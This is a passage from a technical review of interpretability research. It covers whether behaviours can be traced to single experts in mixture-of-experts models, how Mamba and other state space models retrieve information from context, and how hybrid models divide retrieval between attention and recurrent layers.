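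inneratom-ai applied the same limit on loss to 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts models. In the dense Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even the largest Gemma 3 model thus needed a much bigger share than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which suggests that experts may use their neurons more sparsely. But the models come from different families, and the Qwen test left one always-active expert untouched, which would have limited the damage. Needing few neurons per token also does not mean that each neuron has only one job.

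## Whether a behaviour can be traced to a single expert

The tokens that a router sends to an expert show what the expert responds to, but not that the model's output depends on it, because several other experts process the same token and may make up for that expert's absence.

### What an expert responds to and what it causes

*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether routing statistics predict which experts matter in five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The researchers ranked the active experts at 200 token positions per layer by one of four statistics, such as how often the router picks each expert. They set the top-ranked expert's output to zero, then did the same with the bottom-ranked one, and compared the rise in the model's loss. None of the statistics consistently predicted which removal would raise the loss more.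 Even the weight the router gave an expert on that token was a reliable predictor only in OLMoE's last layer, and it was a weak one there.

Removing experts from a single layer often has little effect. In five OLMoE layers between 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083, equivalent to multiplying the right token's probability by about 0.92. In the last layer the loss rose by 0.431, a factor of 0.65, but the median token's loss barely changed, so a minority of tokens accounted for most of the increase. However, *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) cites evidence that removing a few "super experts", which create extremely large activations, is catastrophic, though such broad damage would not tie an expert to any one behaviour.

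*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) found a similar gap for the router. The study asked nine mixture-of-experts models to judge whether a step in a written solution was correct. Probes on the router's scores separated correct from wrong steps fairly well, and copying in the scores from another solution at every layer changed the models' judgements. But scores from a wrong step pushed the judgement further towards "incorrect" than scores from a correct step in only one model, gpt-oss-20b. Copying the residual stream at a single layer instead produced this difference in eight of the nine models. The router's scores contain information about correctness, but little of it reaches the judgement through the choice of experts.

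### Three ways to remove an expert

In the earlier example of a layer with four experts, the router ran experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output was (0.73, −0.19). If a researcher removes expert 1, the result depends on what the other experts do. In this example, expert 4, which the router ranks next, would output (2, −2).

| After expert 1 is gone | New output | Distance from the original |
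|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 keeps its weight of 0.27 | (0, 0.54) | 1.03 |
| Expert 2's weight rises to 1 | (0, 2) | 2.31 |
| The router adds expert 4, with weights of 0.73 for expert 2 and 0.27 for expert 4 | (0.54, 0.92) | 1.13 |

Removing an expert while keeping the routing fixed isolates what that expert contributed on a given token. Letting the router choose a replacement shows whether the model can work without it. An expert can matter in one test but not the other.

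Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, a method for shrinking models by deleting experts, worked out the damage exactly for one layer with a fixed input. If the remaining weights grow to fill the gap, the output moves by

w / (1 − w) × ‖f − c‖

where w is the deleted expert's weight, f is its output and c is the layer's original output. An expert with a large output can therefore be harmless to delete, provided the others already produce nearly the same thing. A replacement can cancel part of the damage, and the effects of deleting several experts do not simply add up. After Song and Zheng deleted a quarter of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it averaged 62.1 on nine benchmarks, compared with 61.6 for the full model.

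*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) points out that intervening on one expert, such as by removing it, can also change which experts later layers run.

### Restoring one expert at a time

If restoring a whole expert layer through activation patching brings back the right answer, one expert may have supplied the entire effect, or eight experts may each have supplied an eighth of it. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*.

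They used CounterFact prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured the logit of the true answer, Virginia, minus the logit of a false one, Milan. As in causal tracing on dense models, they added noise to the subject and then restored values from the clean run. They collected 256 facts per model, using 128 to choose a layer and an expert and the other 128 to test that choice.

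They first restored the output of a whole expert layer at the final position. Then they split that output into parts. Expert e's contribution on prompt x is

cₑ(x) = M(x) − M₋ₑ(x)

where M(x) is the layer's output and M₋ₑ(x) is the output without expert e. The routing stays fixed, so no replacement steps in and the other weights do not change. If the router did not pick e, the contribution is zero. To restore one expert, Lu and colleagues added

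δₑ = cₑ(clean) − cₑ(noised)

to the layer's output in the noised run.

Lu and colleagues considered only experts that were active on at least 64 of the first 128 facts, which excluded experts with a large effect on just one or two. From these they chose the expert with the largest average effect, then used the second half of the facts to compare it with other experts active on the same prompts.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
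|---|---|---|
| Active experts per layer | 8 of 128 | 2 of 8 |
| Effect of restoring the chosen layer | 0.901 (layer 44) | 0.457 (layer 19) |
| Effect of restoring the chosen expert | 0.463 (expert 69) | 0.099 (expert 6) |
| Expert's share of the layer's effect | 51% | 22% |
| Expert's effect minus that of other active experts | +0.400 | −0.175 |

The Qwen result held up under several controls. Expert 69 had a larger effect than the active expert with the closest router weight. The advantage shrank to 0.188 when Lu and colleagues scaled both patches to the same length, but it did not disappear. Patches taken from a different fact did not help (−0.032), so the expert supplies something about the particular fact. Lu and colleagues also repeated the selection with five random splits and five activity thresholds, and they got expert 69 all 25 times.

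The noise had reduced the logit difference by 5.7 on average. Restoring layer 44 recovered only about 16% of that loss, and restoring expert 69 recovered about 8%, half the layer's effect. The true answer never became the model's top prediction. Expert 69 had the largest effect of all active experts on 53 of the 115 facts where Lu and colleagues could rank them.

Its effect also varied with the kind of fact. The effect averaged more than 1 for countries, administrative regions, headquarters and places of work, but was close to zero for genres and playing positions. The expert may help to name places, but each of these groups contains only five to seven facts, and its effect on continents was only 0.29.

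All the patches were at the final position, where the model produces its answer, so the experiment does not identify the experts that retrieve a subject's attributes at the end of the subject's name.

In Mixtral, expert 6 did worse than the other experts partly because it was active on only 83 of the 128 test facts. On those 83, it trailed the other active expert by 0.081. Restoring both active experts gave 0.461, about the same as restoring the layer, which is expected because no other expert contributed to the clean output.

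Lu and colleagues therefore compared this pair with other pairs. Its effect was 0.303 larger than that of randomly chosen pairs, but this is an easy test because most of Mixtral's experts were inactive in both runs, and restoring them changes nothing. The better test used 70 facts for which the noise had changed the router's choice, so that three or four experts were active across the two runs. The original pair's effect was 0.176 larger than the average for the other pairs from this group. This is evidence that the set the router chose contributes, but not that the two experts depend on each other, which would require their joint effect to differ from the sum of their separate effects.

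### Why eight active experts did not dilute the effect

If active experts shared a layer's effect equally, each would supply 12.5% of it in Qwen and 50% in Mixtral. The chosen expert supplied 51% in Qwen and 22% in Mixtral, so the single expert was more important in Qwen, even though Qwen runs more experts at once.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the total number of experts matters more than the number active. In a layer with 128 experts, a single expert can take a narrow role that recurs across many prompts, whereas in a layer with eight, each expert has to cover so much that the two active experts may share the work on a fact. They present this as a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in training data, tokenizer, load balancing and the facts that passed the filter.

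*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) provides some evidence that a behaviour can be traced to a single expert, using small models with extremely narrow experts. Each layer has 1,024 experts, and each expert reads one direction in the residual stream and writes one direction, so it is effectively a single neuron. Blocking one expert reduced the probability of words about time by 33.7% on suitable prompts, and blocking another reduced the probability of geographic words by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but a random expert would rarely be active on the prompt anyway. Even with experts this narrow, Ternovtsii and Bilak judged only about 15% to have one coherent subject.

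### Excluding the top experts for a relation

In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for experts that serve a whole relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals. They estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the right answer, took the 100 most important neurons, and ranked experts by how many of these each contained. Then they excluded the top one, five or ten experts.

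The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Relation | Model | None excluded | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| | OLMoE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | Mixtral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
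| | OLMoE | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| | Mixtral | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Colour inside a fruit | Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| | OLMoE | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Mixtral | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Excluding one expert usually had little effect, and larger losses came only after excluding five or ten. Mixtral was the least affected on capitals and languages, even though ten experts are 4% of its total and only 1% of OLMoE's. This agrees with Lu and colleagues, who did not find an important single expert in Mixtral. The paper's abstract gives a 76% drop for OLMoE, but the model's score on capitals fell *to* 0.76, a drop of 24%.

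The experiment by Li and colleagues is better evidence that several experts matter than that those experts are specific to one relation. The researchers did not exclude ten random experts for comparison, and some experts ranked highly for several relations. In Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, expert 59 in layer 20 was among the top five for capitals, languages and birthplaces.

### Finding experts through inconsistent answers

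A model may answer a question correctly in Romanian but wrongly in Bengali. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used such differences to find experts for individual facts. They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B hundreds of difficult questions in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset.

1. For each question, divide the languages into those with right answers and those with wrong ones.
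2. Average each expert's router weight over the prompt and the answer, and subtract its usual weight in that language.
3. Select experts with significantly higher weights in the languages with right answers, up to 25 per question. Leave out the first and last few layers, and experts that many questions use heavily.
4. Deactivate all the selected experts together, let the router choose replacements, and ask again.

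| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts deactivated, on average | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Right answers lost | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost with another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Lost with random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) notes that deactivation is a fairly mild intervention because it removes only one of the router's many options. Losing nearly half of the right answers this way is strong evidence that the selected groups matter for their questions. But Bandarkar and colleagues always deactivated each group as a whole, so the result is not evidence about any single expert in it.

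The method selects experts that are unusually active on a question, while the comparison groups, random experts and experts selected for another question, are probably less active on it. Some of the gap may therefore arise because deactivating the selected experts removes more of the model's computation. A stricter control would deactivate equally active experts whose weights do not differ between right and wrong answers. The averages also include the answer itself, so the method could select experts that process the words "Homo habilis" after the model has written them, as well as experts that helped retrieve the name.

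Deactivating the selected experts also turned 3% to 4% of wrong answers into right ones, more than repeated runs normally do. Bandarkar and colleagues infer that the model can retrieve a fact by other routes. If so, the test underestimates how much the selected experts normally contribute. But deactivating random experts corrected answers at almost the same rate, so disturbing the model in general could also explain the corrections. The method works only for facts that a model recalls unreliably, and was much less effective when the model was right in over 80% of languages.

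These results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' single expert in Qwen3. Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts that distinguish one fact from the rest. They excluded the last six layers, which include layer 44, and screened out experts that serve many questions. Lu and colleagues looked for an expert that many facts share, and expert 69 was active on 116 of their 128 test facts.

### Neuron, expert or routed set

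Herbst and colleagues call the expert an effective unit of analysis, but the interventions support this only in some places. A layer's output is a sum over experts, and each expert's output is a sum over neurons. A researcher can therefore start with the routed set, meaning all the experts active on a token, and divide it further only if one part has a clearly larger effect than comparable active parts. This method narrows the effect to a single expert in layer 44 of Qwen3, but in layer 19 of Mixtral the evidence so far narrows it only to the routed pair of experts.

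The routed set is the safest unit for explaining one prediction, but it is hard to reuse because there are so many possible sets. Mixtral has 28 possible pairs per layer, while a Qwen3 layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight. Researchers also can't drop experts from a set just because their outputs look similar. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) found in six models that experts chosen together overlap in the directions they use, but that the later choices can still improve predictions.

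Larger groups do not necessarily correspond to a skill either. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, masked groups of 16 experts in Command A+, a model with 128 experts per layer. They chose the groups from routing patterns for three languages and for mathematics, code and general reasoning. Only the Arabic group passed their strictest test, which required that masking a group have a larger effect than masking random groups and damage its own domain at least three times as much as any other. The way the groups were defined may partly explain this result. The paper identifies the overlap between the Spanish and Arabic groups as experts 30 and 86 without naming layers, which suggests that each group is a list of expert numbers masked in every layer, even though expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next.

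When an expert serves unrelated features, neurons are a better unit of analysis than the whole expert. They also allow comparisons with parts of the model that the router doesn't control. In Qwen1.5-MoE, Li and colleagues found that about 75% of the 100 most important neurons were in the shared expert, which runs on every token. A search limited to the experts that the router chooses would miss those neurons.

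## How state space models find information in their context

Mixture-of-experts models still use attention to fetch information from earlier tokens. A state space model keeps no list of earlier tokens to search, so the answer to a question must already be in its fixed-size state when the question arrives. Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about how Mamba retrieves information, but they examined very different models and their results are closer than they seem. One found that Mamba retrieves information in a single layer, unlike a transformer, and the other found the same two-step mechanism in Mamba and transformers.

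### The Mamba update

A Mamba layer turns each residual stream vector into a larger set of numbers, called channels. Falcon-Mamba-7B, for example, has 8,192 channels per layer. In each channel, a short convolution first mixes the current token's number x with those of the three tokens before it:

u(t) = σ(w₀ x(t) + w₁ x(t − 1) + w₂ x(t − 2) + w₃ x(t − 3))

The weights w are the same for every text, and σ is a nonlinear function. The channel then updates its state h, a list of N numbers, and computes an output s from it:

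h(t) = a(t) ⊗ h(t − 1) + Δ(t) u(t) b(t)

s(t) = c(t) · h(t)

The layer computes the lists b and c and the positive number Δ from the convolution's output, so they too can depend on the last four tokens. Δ sets the gate a(t) = exp(−Δ(t) λ), where λ is positive and fixed after training. With λ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the gate is 0.99 and the state hardly changes. With Δ = 3, the gate is 0.05, and the layer erases most of the old state and writes the new token strongly. A separate output gate, g, then multiplies s.

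If the gate stays at 1, the output is a weighted sum over all positions τ up to t:

s(t) = Σ (c(t) · b(τ)) Δ(τ) u(τ)

Mamba's computation resembles attention, with c as the query, b as the key and u as the value. But Mamba has no softmax to sharpen the weights, and in practice the gate shrinks the contributions of older tokens.

In the original Mamba (Mamba-1), each channel has its own Δ and λ, while all channels in a layer share b and c. Each channel therefore weights earlier tokens in its own way. This makes a channel the closest equivalent of an attention head, although it carries only one number per token. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) gives a form of its update in which each head has a single gate value per token, so all the head's channels weight earlier tokens in the same way. A count of important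 units in Mamba-1 is therefore not comparable with a count of heads in Mamba-2 or a transformer. *Mamba-3* (2026) changes the recurrence again, but the findings below all concern the first two versions or related designs.

### One recall task in two architectures

In associative recall, a model reads pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and must produce the matching value. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3.

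A two-layer transformer can solve this by induction:

1. In layer 0, a head at "3" attends to the preceding token and records that it was "C".
2. In layer 1, a head at the final "C" searches for a position with that record, finds "3" and copies it.

Mamba can do both steps in one layer:

1. At "F", the convolution's window covers "2 C 3 F", so the layer has both "C" and "3" available. It writes "3" into the state with a b that stands for "C".
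2. At the final "C", the layer computes a c that matches this b, and the output is "3".

The transformer stores the pair in the residual stream at "3", where a researcher can find it between layers. In Mamba, the pair exists only inside the layer, so a researcher looking at the residual stream finds nothing until the answer appears at the last token.

Arora and colleagues used this difference to distinguish the two solutions. They trained small two-layer models from scratch on sequences of 32 pairs, with a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. They then corrupted the relevant key, such as the first "C" in the example, and restored the original residual stream between the two layers at one position.

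If restoring the value's position brings the answer back, layer 0 has stored the pair there, as in induction. If restoring the final token works, layer 0 has already retrieved the answer. If restoring the key works, layer 1 has to do the whole task. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for models with a 256-dimensional residual stream.

| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at final token |
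|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Based alternates short convolutions with a form of attention without softmax. DeltaNet is a recurrent design that replaces the old value when a key repeats, and Hyena relies on long convolutions. Based stores the key-value pair at the value's position, like the attention model, while the other three retrieve the answer in layer 0. H3 and BaseConv hardly learned the task.

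Among the Mamba models of different widths, only the one with 32 dimensions retrieved the answer in layer 1. Training one-layer models provided a further check. Mamba answered 96% of questions correctly with one layer and 91% with two. The attention and Based models failed with one layer, as expected if they need two layers for induction.

### What the short convolution does

Arora and colleagues then changed the width of Mamba's convolution. Performance was near zero with a width of 1, which covers only the current token, and jumped with a width of 2, which also covers the previous token.

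To see what the convolution carried, they restored its output inside the layer after corrupting the key. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, information about the key had moved to the *next* key, which is "F" in the example. In the tenth, it had moved to the value, in layer 1. A convolution of width 2 cannot carry "C" as far as "F", so a model with that width probably forms the pair at "3" instead.

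From this result, Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction after all. Like a transformer, it combines a key with its value and then retrieves the value, but it does both inside one layer. Their first test could not detect the intermediate step because it intervened only between layers. Searching for an induction circuit by layer and token position would therefore give different answers for the two architectures, even though the steps are similar.

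Mamba may not need the convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, trained one-layer models on a version of the task with several questions per sequence. After careful tuning of the learning rate, Mamba scored 99% with the convolution and 98% without it. Mamba learned the task only within a narrow range of learning rates, while attention learned it over a wide range. Arora and colleagues also varied the learning rate, but a coarse search can miss a narrow range, so a model that is hard to train can look like one that cannot do the task.

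Okpekpe and Orvieto also added a convolution to a one-layer attention model, and its accuracy rose from 2% to 99%. This supports the idea that a convolution can replace the first layer of an induction circuit. Their results for Mamba without a convolution are harder to explain, because they measured accuracy and training curves but did not trace how the state alone pairs a key with the token after it.

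Boesch and Wee compared one-layer models, each with a state of 1,024 numbers, using 32 pairs. Adding a convolution raised accuracy from 15% to 59% in Mamba-2 and from 52% to 98% in Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in several recent Qwen models. Without a convolution, Gated DeltaNet reached 87% when they tuned the learning rate, but Mamba-2 never exceeded 17%.

So learning rates explain much of the convolution's apparent importance in Gated DeltaNet, but not in this version of Mamba-2. But Boesch and Wee wrote this version themselves, and it learned less well than the official one, which scored 87% with the convolution at the same state size. The evidence is consistent with the idea that the convolution gives Mamba an easy way to pair neighbouring tokens, which the model usually learns to use during training.

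### Keys and values that are not neighbours

Related words in ordinary text are rarely a fixed distance apart. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork", where a model has to connect John with chicken even if the sentence instead says that John *decided to have* chicken. They built a second task, associative treecall, from an artificial grammar in which the distance between key and value varies.

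Mamba matched or outperformed every other architecture on this task at every width. With its convolution, it still retrieved the answer in a single layer. Without the convolution, it had failed the first task, but here the 256-dimensional model scored 93.4%, slightly above Based at 92.2%. Restoring the value's position now recovered most of the lost performance. This version of Mamba had learned two-layer induction, with the first layer's recurrent state serving the same function as a transformer's previous-token head.

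This comparison is better evidence about architecture than the one between Mamba and attention, because it changes a single small component and the function moves from one layer to two. The task is fairly easy, though, because it has only 20 symbols and the grammar makes some pairings more likely than others, so a model can partly memorise them. When Arora and colleagues held some pairings out of training, accuracy dropped in every architecture, and the best attention model fell from 96% to 68%. The position where restoring worked mostly stayed the same on the new pairings, which suggests the models were using the same mechanism less reliably.

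### Gather-and-aggregate heads in pretrained models

In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) examined large models trained on ordinary text and found a mechanism with two kinds of head. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) illustrates it with a dictionary that has one entry per line, such as "scallops:50". A gather head collects "scallops" and "50" into the newline token at the end of the entry. When the model must later output the value of "scallops", an aggregate head compares the newline tokens, selects the matching one and copies the value stored there.

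Models can use the same mechanism to answer multiple-choice questions. In MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, the model has to answer with the letter of the right option. A gather head collects the information in each option into that option's final token, and an aggregate head selects one option and passes on its letter.

Bick and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B (a transformer), Falcon-Mamba-7B (a Mamba-1 model) and Llamba-8B (a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B). They removed layers from the end of each model. Scores on tests of general knowledge fell gradually, but MMLU scores stayed stable until they removed one particular layer. They then kept each model up to that layer and removed all but a few heads from the last two remaining layers. The table gives MMLU accuracy, where guessing scores 25%.

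| Heads kept in the last two layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

In Llama, one gather head (head 22 of layer 16) and one aggregate head (head 24 of layer 17) are enough to find information in the context, and removing either reduces accuracy to chance. Llamba needs one gather head and two aggregate heads, and Falcon-Mamba needs four channels of each kind. Removing only one kind lowers accuracy less in these two models than in Llama, so either each kind can partly do the task alone or earlier layers do part of it.

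In a further test, Bick and colleagues restricted what the remaining heads could attend to. Gather heads could attend only within one answer option, and aggregate heads only to the options' final tokens. MMLU accuracy stayed the same in all three models. This is the best evidence that the state space models use the mechanism, because it tests the proposed route for information as well as the importance of the heads.

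Falcon-Mamba is stronger evidence than Llamba because it is independent of Llama. Its channels are in layers 35 and 36 of 64. Llamba's heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same as Llama's, and it may have inherited them by learning to imitate Llama.

### How much depends on a single head

The drop from 66% to about 25% was measured in a model that had already lost every other head in those two layers, along with all the layers after them. In the full Llama-3.1-8B, other heads can partly compensate. On a dictionary with 20 entries, the full model found the right value 85.6% of the time, and accuracy fell to 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

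The pruned Llama scored 39% on knowledge tests with or without the two heads, which Bick and colleagues take as evidence that the heads serve retrieval and not knowledge. But guessing on these six tests would score about 33% on average, so the scores could not have fallen much. The comparison is fairer in the full model, where disabling 20 retrieval heads reduced MMLU accuracy from 68.1% to 38.1% but the knowledge score only from 68.5% to 64.8%.

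It is unclear which heads that test disabled. Bick and colleagues chose them by how much removing each one hurt the dictionary task. Their published list of the top 50 for Llama-3.1-8B includes neither of the two heads above, even though they cite it as evidence for the aggregate head. Every head on the list is numbered 23 or lower, although the model's heads are numbered up to 31. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads per layer, and its list shares many entries with this one, so the list labelled Llama-3.1-8B may belong to the smaller model.

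Retrieval seems to be more spread out in state space models than in transformers. In Llamba-8B, disabling 30 heads reduced MMLU accuracy only from 60.7% to 58.1%. Bick and colleagues attribute this to smoother weighting: a Llama head attends sharply to the right newline, while a Mamba head also gives weight to neighbouring tokens, so the model needs several weaker heads to do the same job. But Llamba-3B lost 10 points after only 10 heads were disabled, and Llamba-8B became much worse at predicting the last word of LAMBADA passages, which requires information from earlier in the text. The amount of redundancy therefore depends on the model and the test. In hybrid models, attention layers do most of the aggregating.

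### Whether the two findings conflict

Arora and colleagues report that Mamba and transformers solve recall differently, while Bick and colleagues report that both architectures develop the same mechanism. Bick and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the choice of models. Arora and colleagues trained models with up to three layers on artificial sequences, whereas large pretrained models have dozens of layers and learn from natural text.

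The convolution explains part of the conflict. Both studies describe a first step that brings related tokens together and a second step that retrieves the result, but they disagree about whether Mamba does this in one layer or two. A convolution that covers four tokens can join "C" and "3", but it can't collect a long answer option into its final token. That requires something with a longer reach, such as the recurrent state of an earlier layer, which joined the tokens when Arora and colleagues removed the convolution.

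Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because Mamba used only one layer on the grammar task even though the distances varied. Having more layers may also matter. Restoring the key, value and final token in Falcon-Mamba one layer at a time on the dictionary task would show directly where the model forms the pairs.

An earlier circuit study also complicates the contrast between artificial and pretrained models. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined a pretrained Mamba-1 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, using a three-name version of the task. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the model has to name the recipient, "Lucas". The model answered about 96% of such prompts correctly.

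Most of the retrieval took place in layer 39. Patching the input to layer 39 or layer 0 with values from a prompt with different names affected the answer more than patching any other layer's input. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then blocked every layer from passing prompt-specific information between tokens, and unblocked layers one at a time until the model could do the task again. Layer 39 was always the first they needed to unblock. Layer 0 could stay blocked in 82% of cases, so it probably processes each name at its own token.

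Inside layer 39, the convolution moved each name one token forward before it entered the state. Arora and colleagues later found this kind of shift in their small models. The layer then wrote the answer only at the final token. Removing all its connections from other positions reduced the circuit's accuracy from 85.2% to 83.8%.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also change the answer by editing the input to the state. They averaged the layer's values for each name over many prompts, then subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another. This made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in a prompt, but much less so with the second occurrences of the two repeated names. The convolution in layer 39 is too short to detect a repetition, so earlier layers must have marked the repeated names.

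So this pretrained model did its main retrieval step in one layer with the help of a convolution, although it relied on earlier layers to prepare the names. The test suits a short convolution because all the names were single tokens and the prompts followed four templates. *Towards Universality* (2024) similarly found that a pretrained Mamba completes repeated patterns with a mechanism close to a transformer's, though the steps differ slightly. Across these studies, the number of layers used for retrieval seems to depend on the task and the model's depth as well as on whether it has attention.

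### How many facts a state can hold

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how many pairs Mamba's state can hold. They simplified Mamba to a convolution of width 2 and a state with no gates or nonlinear functions. The convolution places each key next to its value, and the layer adds their product to a table H:

H = Σ v kᵀ, summed over all the pairs

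At a query q, the layer computes

H q = Σ v (k · q)

If all keys are perpendicular, k · q is zero for every key except the matching one, and the layer returns exactly the right value. This requires as many dimensions as there are symbols in the vocabulary. With fewer, the keys overlap slightly. If k · q is 1 for the matching key and 0.1 or −0.1 for each of the others, the output is the right value plus or minus a tenth of every other value in the text. Each additional fact adds noise, and retrieval fails when the noise outweighs the answer.

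For F facts, a vocabulary of V symbols, D residual stream dimensions and N state numbers per channel, Koren and colleagues estimate the probability of a correct answer to a single question as

p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table applies this formula to a model with D = 64 and N = 16.

| Facts | Vocabulary | Predicted accuracy |
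|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 97% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 81% |
| 16 | 50,000 | 84% |

Doubling the number of facts lowers accuracy more than multiplying the vocabulary by almost 50. High accuracy requires a state whose size grows in proportion to F log V, where F is the number of facts and V is the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues also prove that every recurrent model with a fixed-size state has a limit of this form, so a better update rule can improve the constant but not remove the limit.

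The simplified models that Koren and colleagues trained followed the formula closely, and their weights had the predicted structure. Recall failed completely without the convolution. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape after the researchers adjusted one constant to fit the data. They kept the best result from several training runs, so the formula describes what a state can hold, not what training usually achieves. For pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, they report only general trends. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose, and the model with the largest state retained the most.

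Adding layers helped as much as increasing N by the same factor. Splitting a layer's channels into heads made no difference when the heads shared b and c, as they do in Mamba-2. This suggests that the number of heads is a poor indicator of how much a Mamba-2 layer can remember.

In a transformer, a researcher can locate the key and value at one position and delete them. According to the theory, Mamba instead spreads every remembered fact over its whole state, where it overlaps with all the others, so no single number belongs to one fact. Koren and colleagues could still recover the facts by multiplying a trained model's state by matrices derived from its own weights, which turned the apparently random numbers into a readable table of keys and values.

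A recurrent model can also fail long before its state is full. Boesch and Wee gave two-layer models only four pairs, then irrelevant tokens, then a question. Gated DeltaNet with a convolution had recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly, but on this task it scored 1.8%, no better than chance, even in sequences of 64 tokens. Mamba-2 did equally badly, while attention scored 100%.

Boesch and Wee then varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, without changing the architecture. Gated DeltaNet exceeded 80% accuracy in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 when they kept the distance fixed and asked more questions per sequence instead. These models read the text in both directions, but a left-to-right version trained with both varied distances and more questions succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. The earlier failure therefore came from training, not the size of the state. Among the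 small recurrent models in this comparison, they tried varying the distance only on Gated DeltaNet, so it is unknown whether Mamba-2 would also recover.

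## The division of labour in models that mix attention and recurrence

A recurrent layer's fixed-size state can hold only a limited number of facts, so hybrid models keep some attention layers that can look up earlier text directly. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) gives the usual description, in which recurrent layers track state over long sequences and full attention retrieves precise content. Michalak and Abreu (2025) drew the stronger conclusion that recurrent layers do no retrieval. Experiments from 2026 suggest instead that recurrent layers often prepare the lookup that attention performs, and that in some models they also do a little retrieval themselves.

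### Segregation, preference and dependence

Functional segregation means that one type of component does all of a job and the other type does none of it, while preference means that one type does most of it. Dependence means only that a component is necessary for the job, which can be true even if the component doesn't do the job itself.

If retrieval fails after researchers remove attention, they have shown that retrieval depends on attention. To show that it happens only in the attention layers, they also need evidence that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval while attention is working.

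### Removing attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) studied three hybrid models: RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B, which have two recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has seven. They tested needle-in-a-haystack retrieval, in which a model has to find one sentence in a long, unrelated text. They used 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens and a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco.

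Michalak and Abreu ranked attention heads by entropy. For a head that gives weight a(t) to token t, this is

H = −Σ a(t) log₂ a(t)

A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0, and a head that spreads it evenly over 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10. Michalak and Abreu kept the heads with the lowest entropy, which are the most focused, and set the outputs of the others to zero. In the main runs they did this only while the model wrote its answer, not while it read the prompt.

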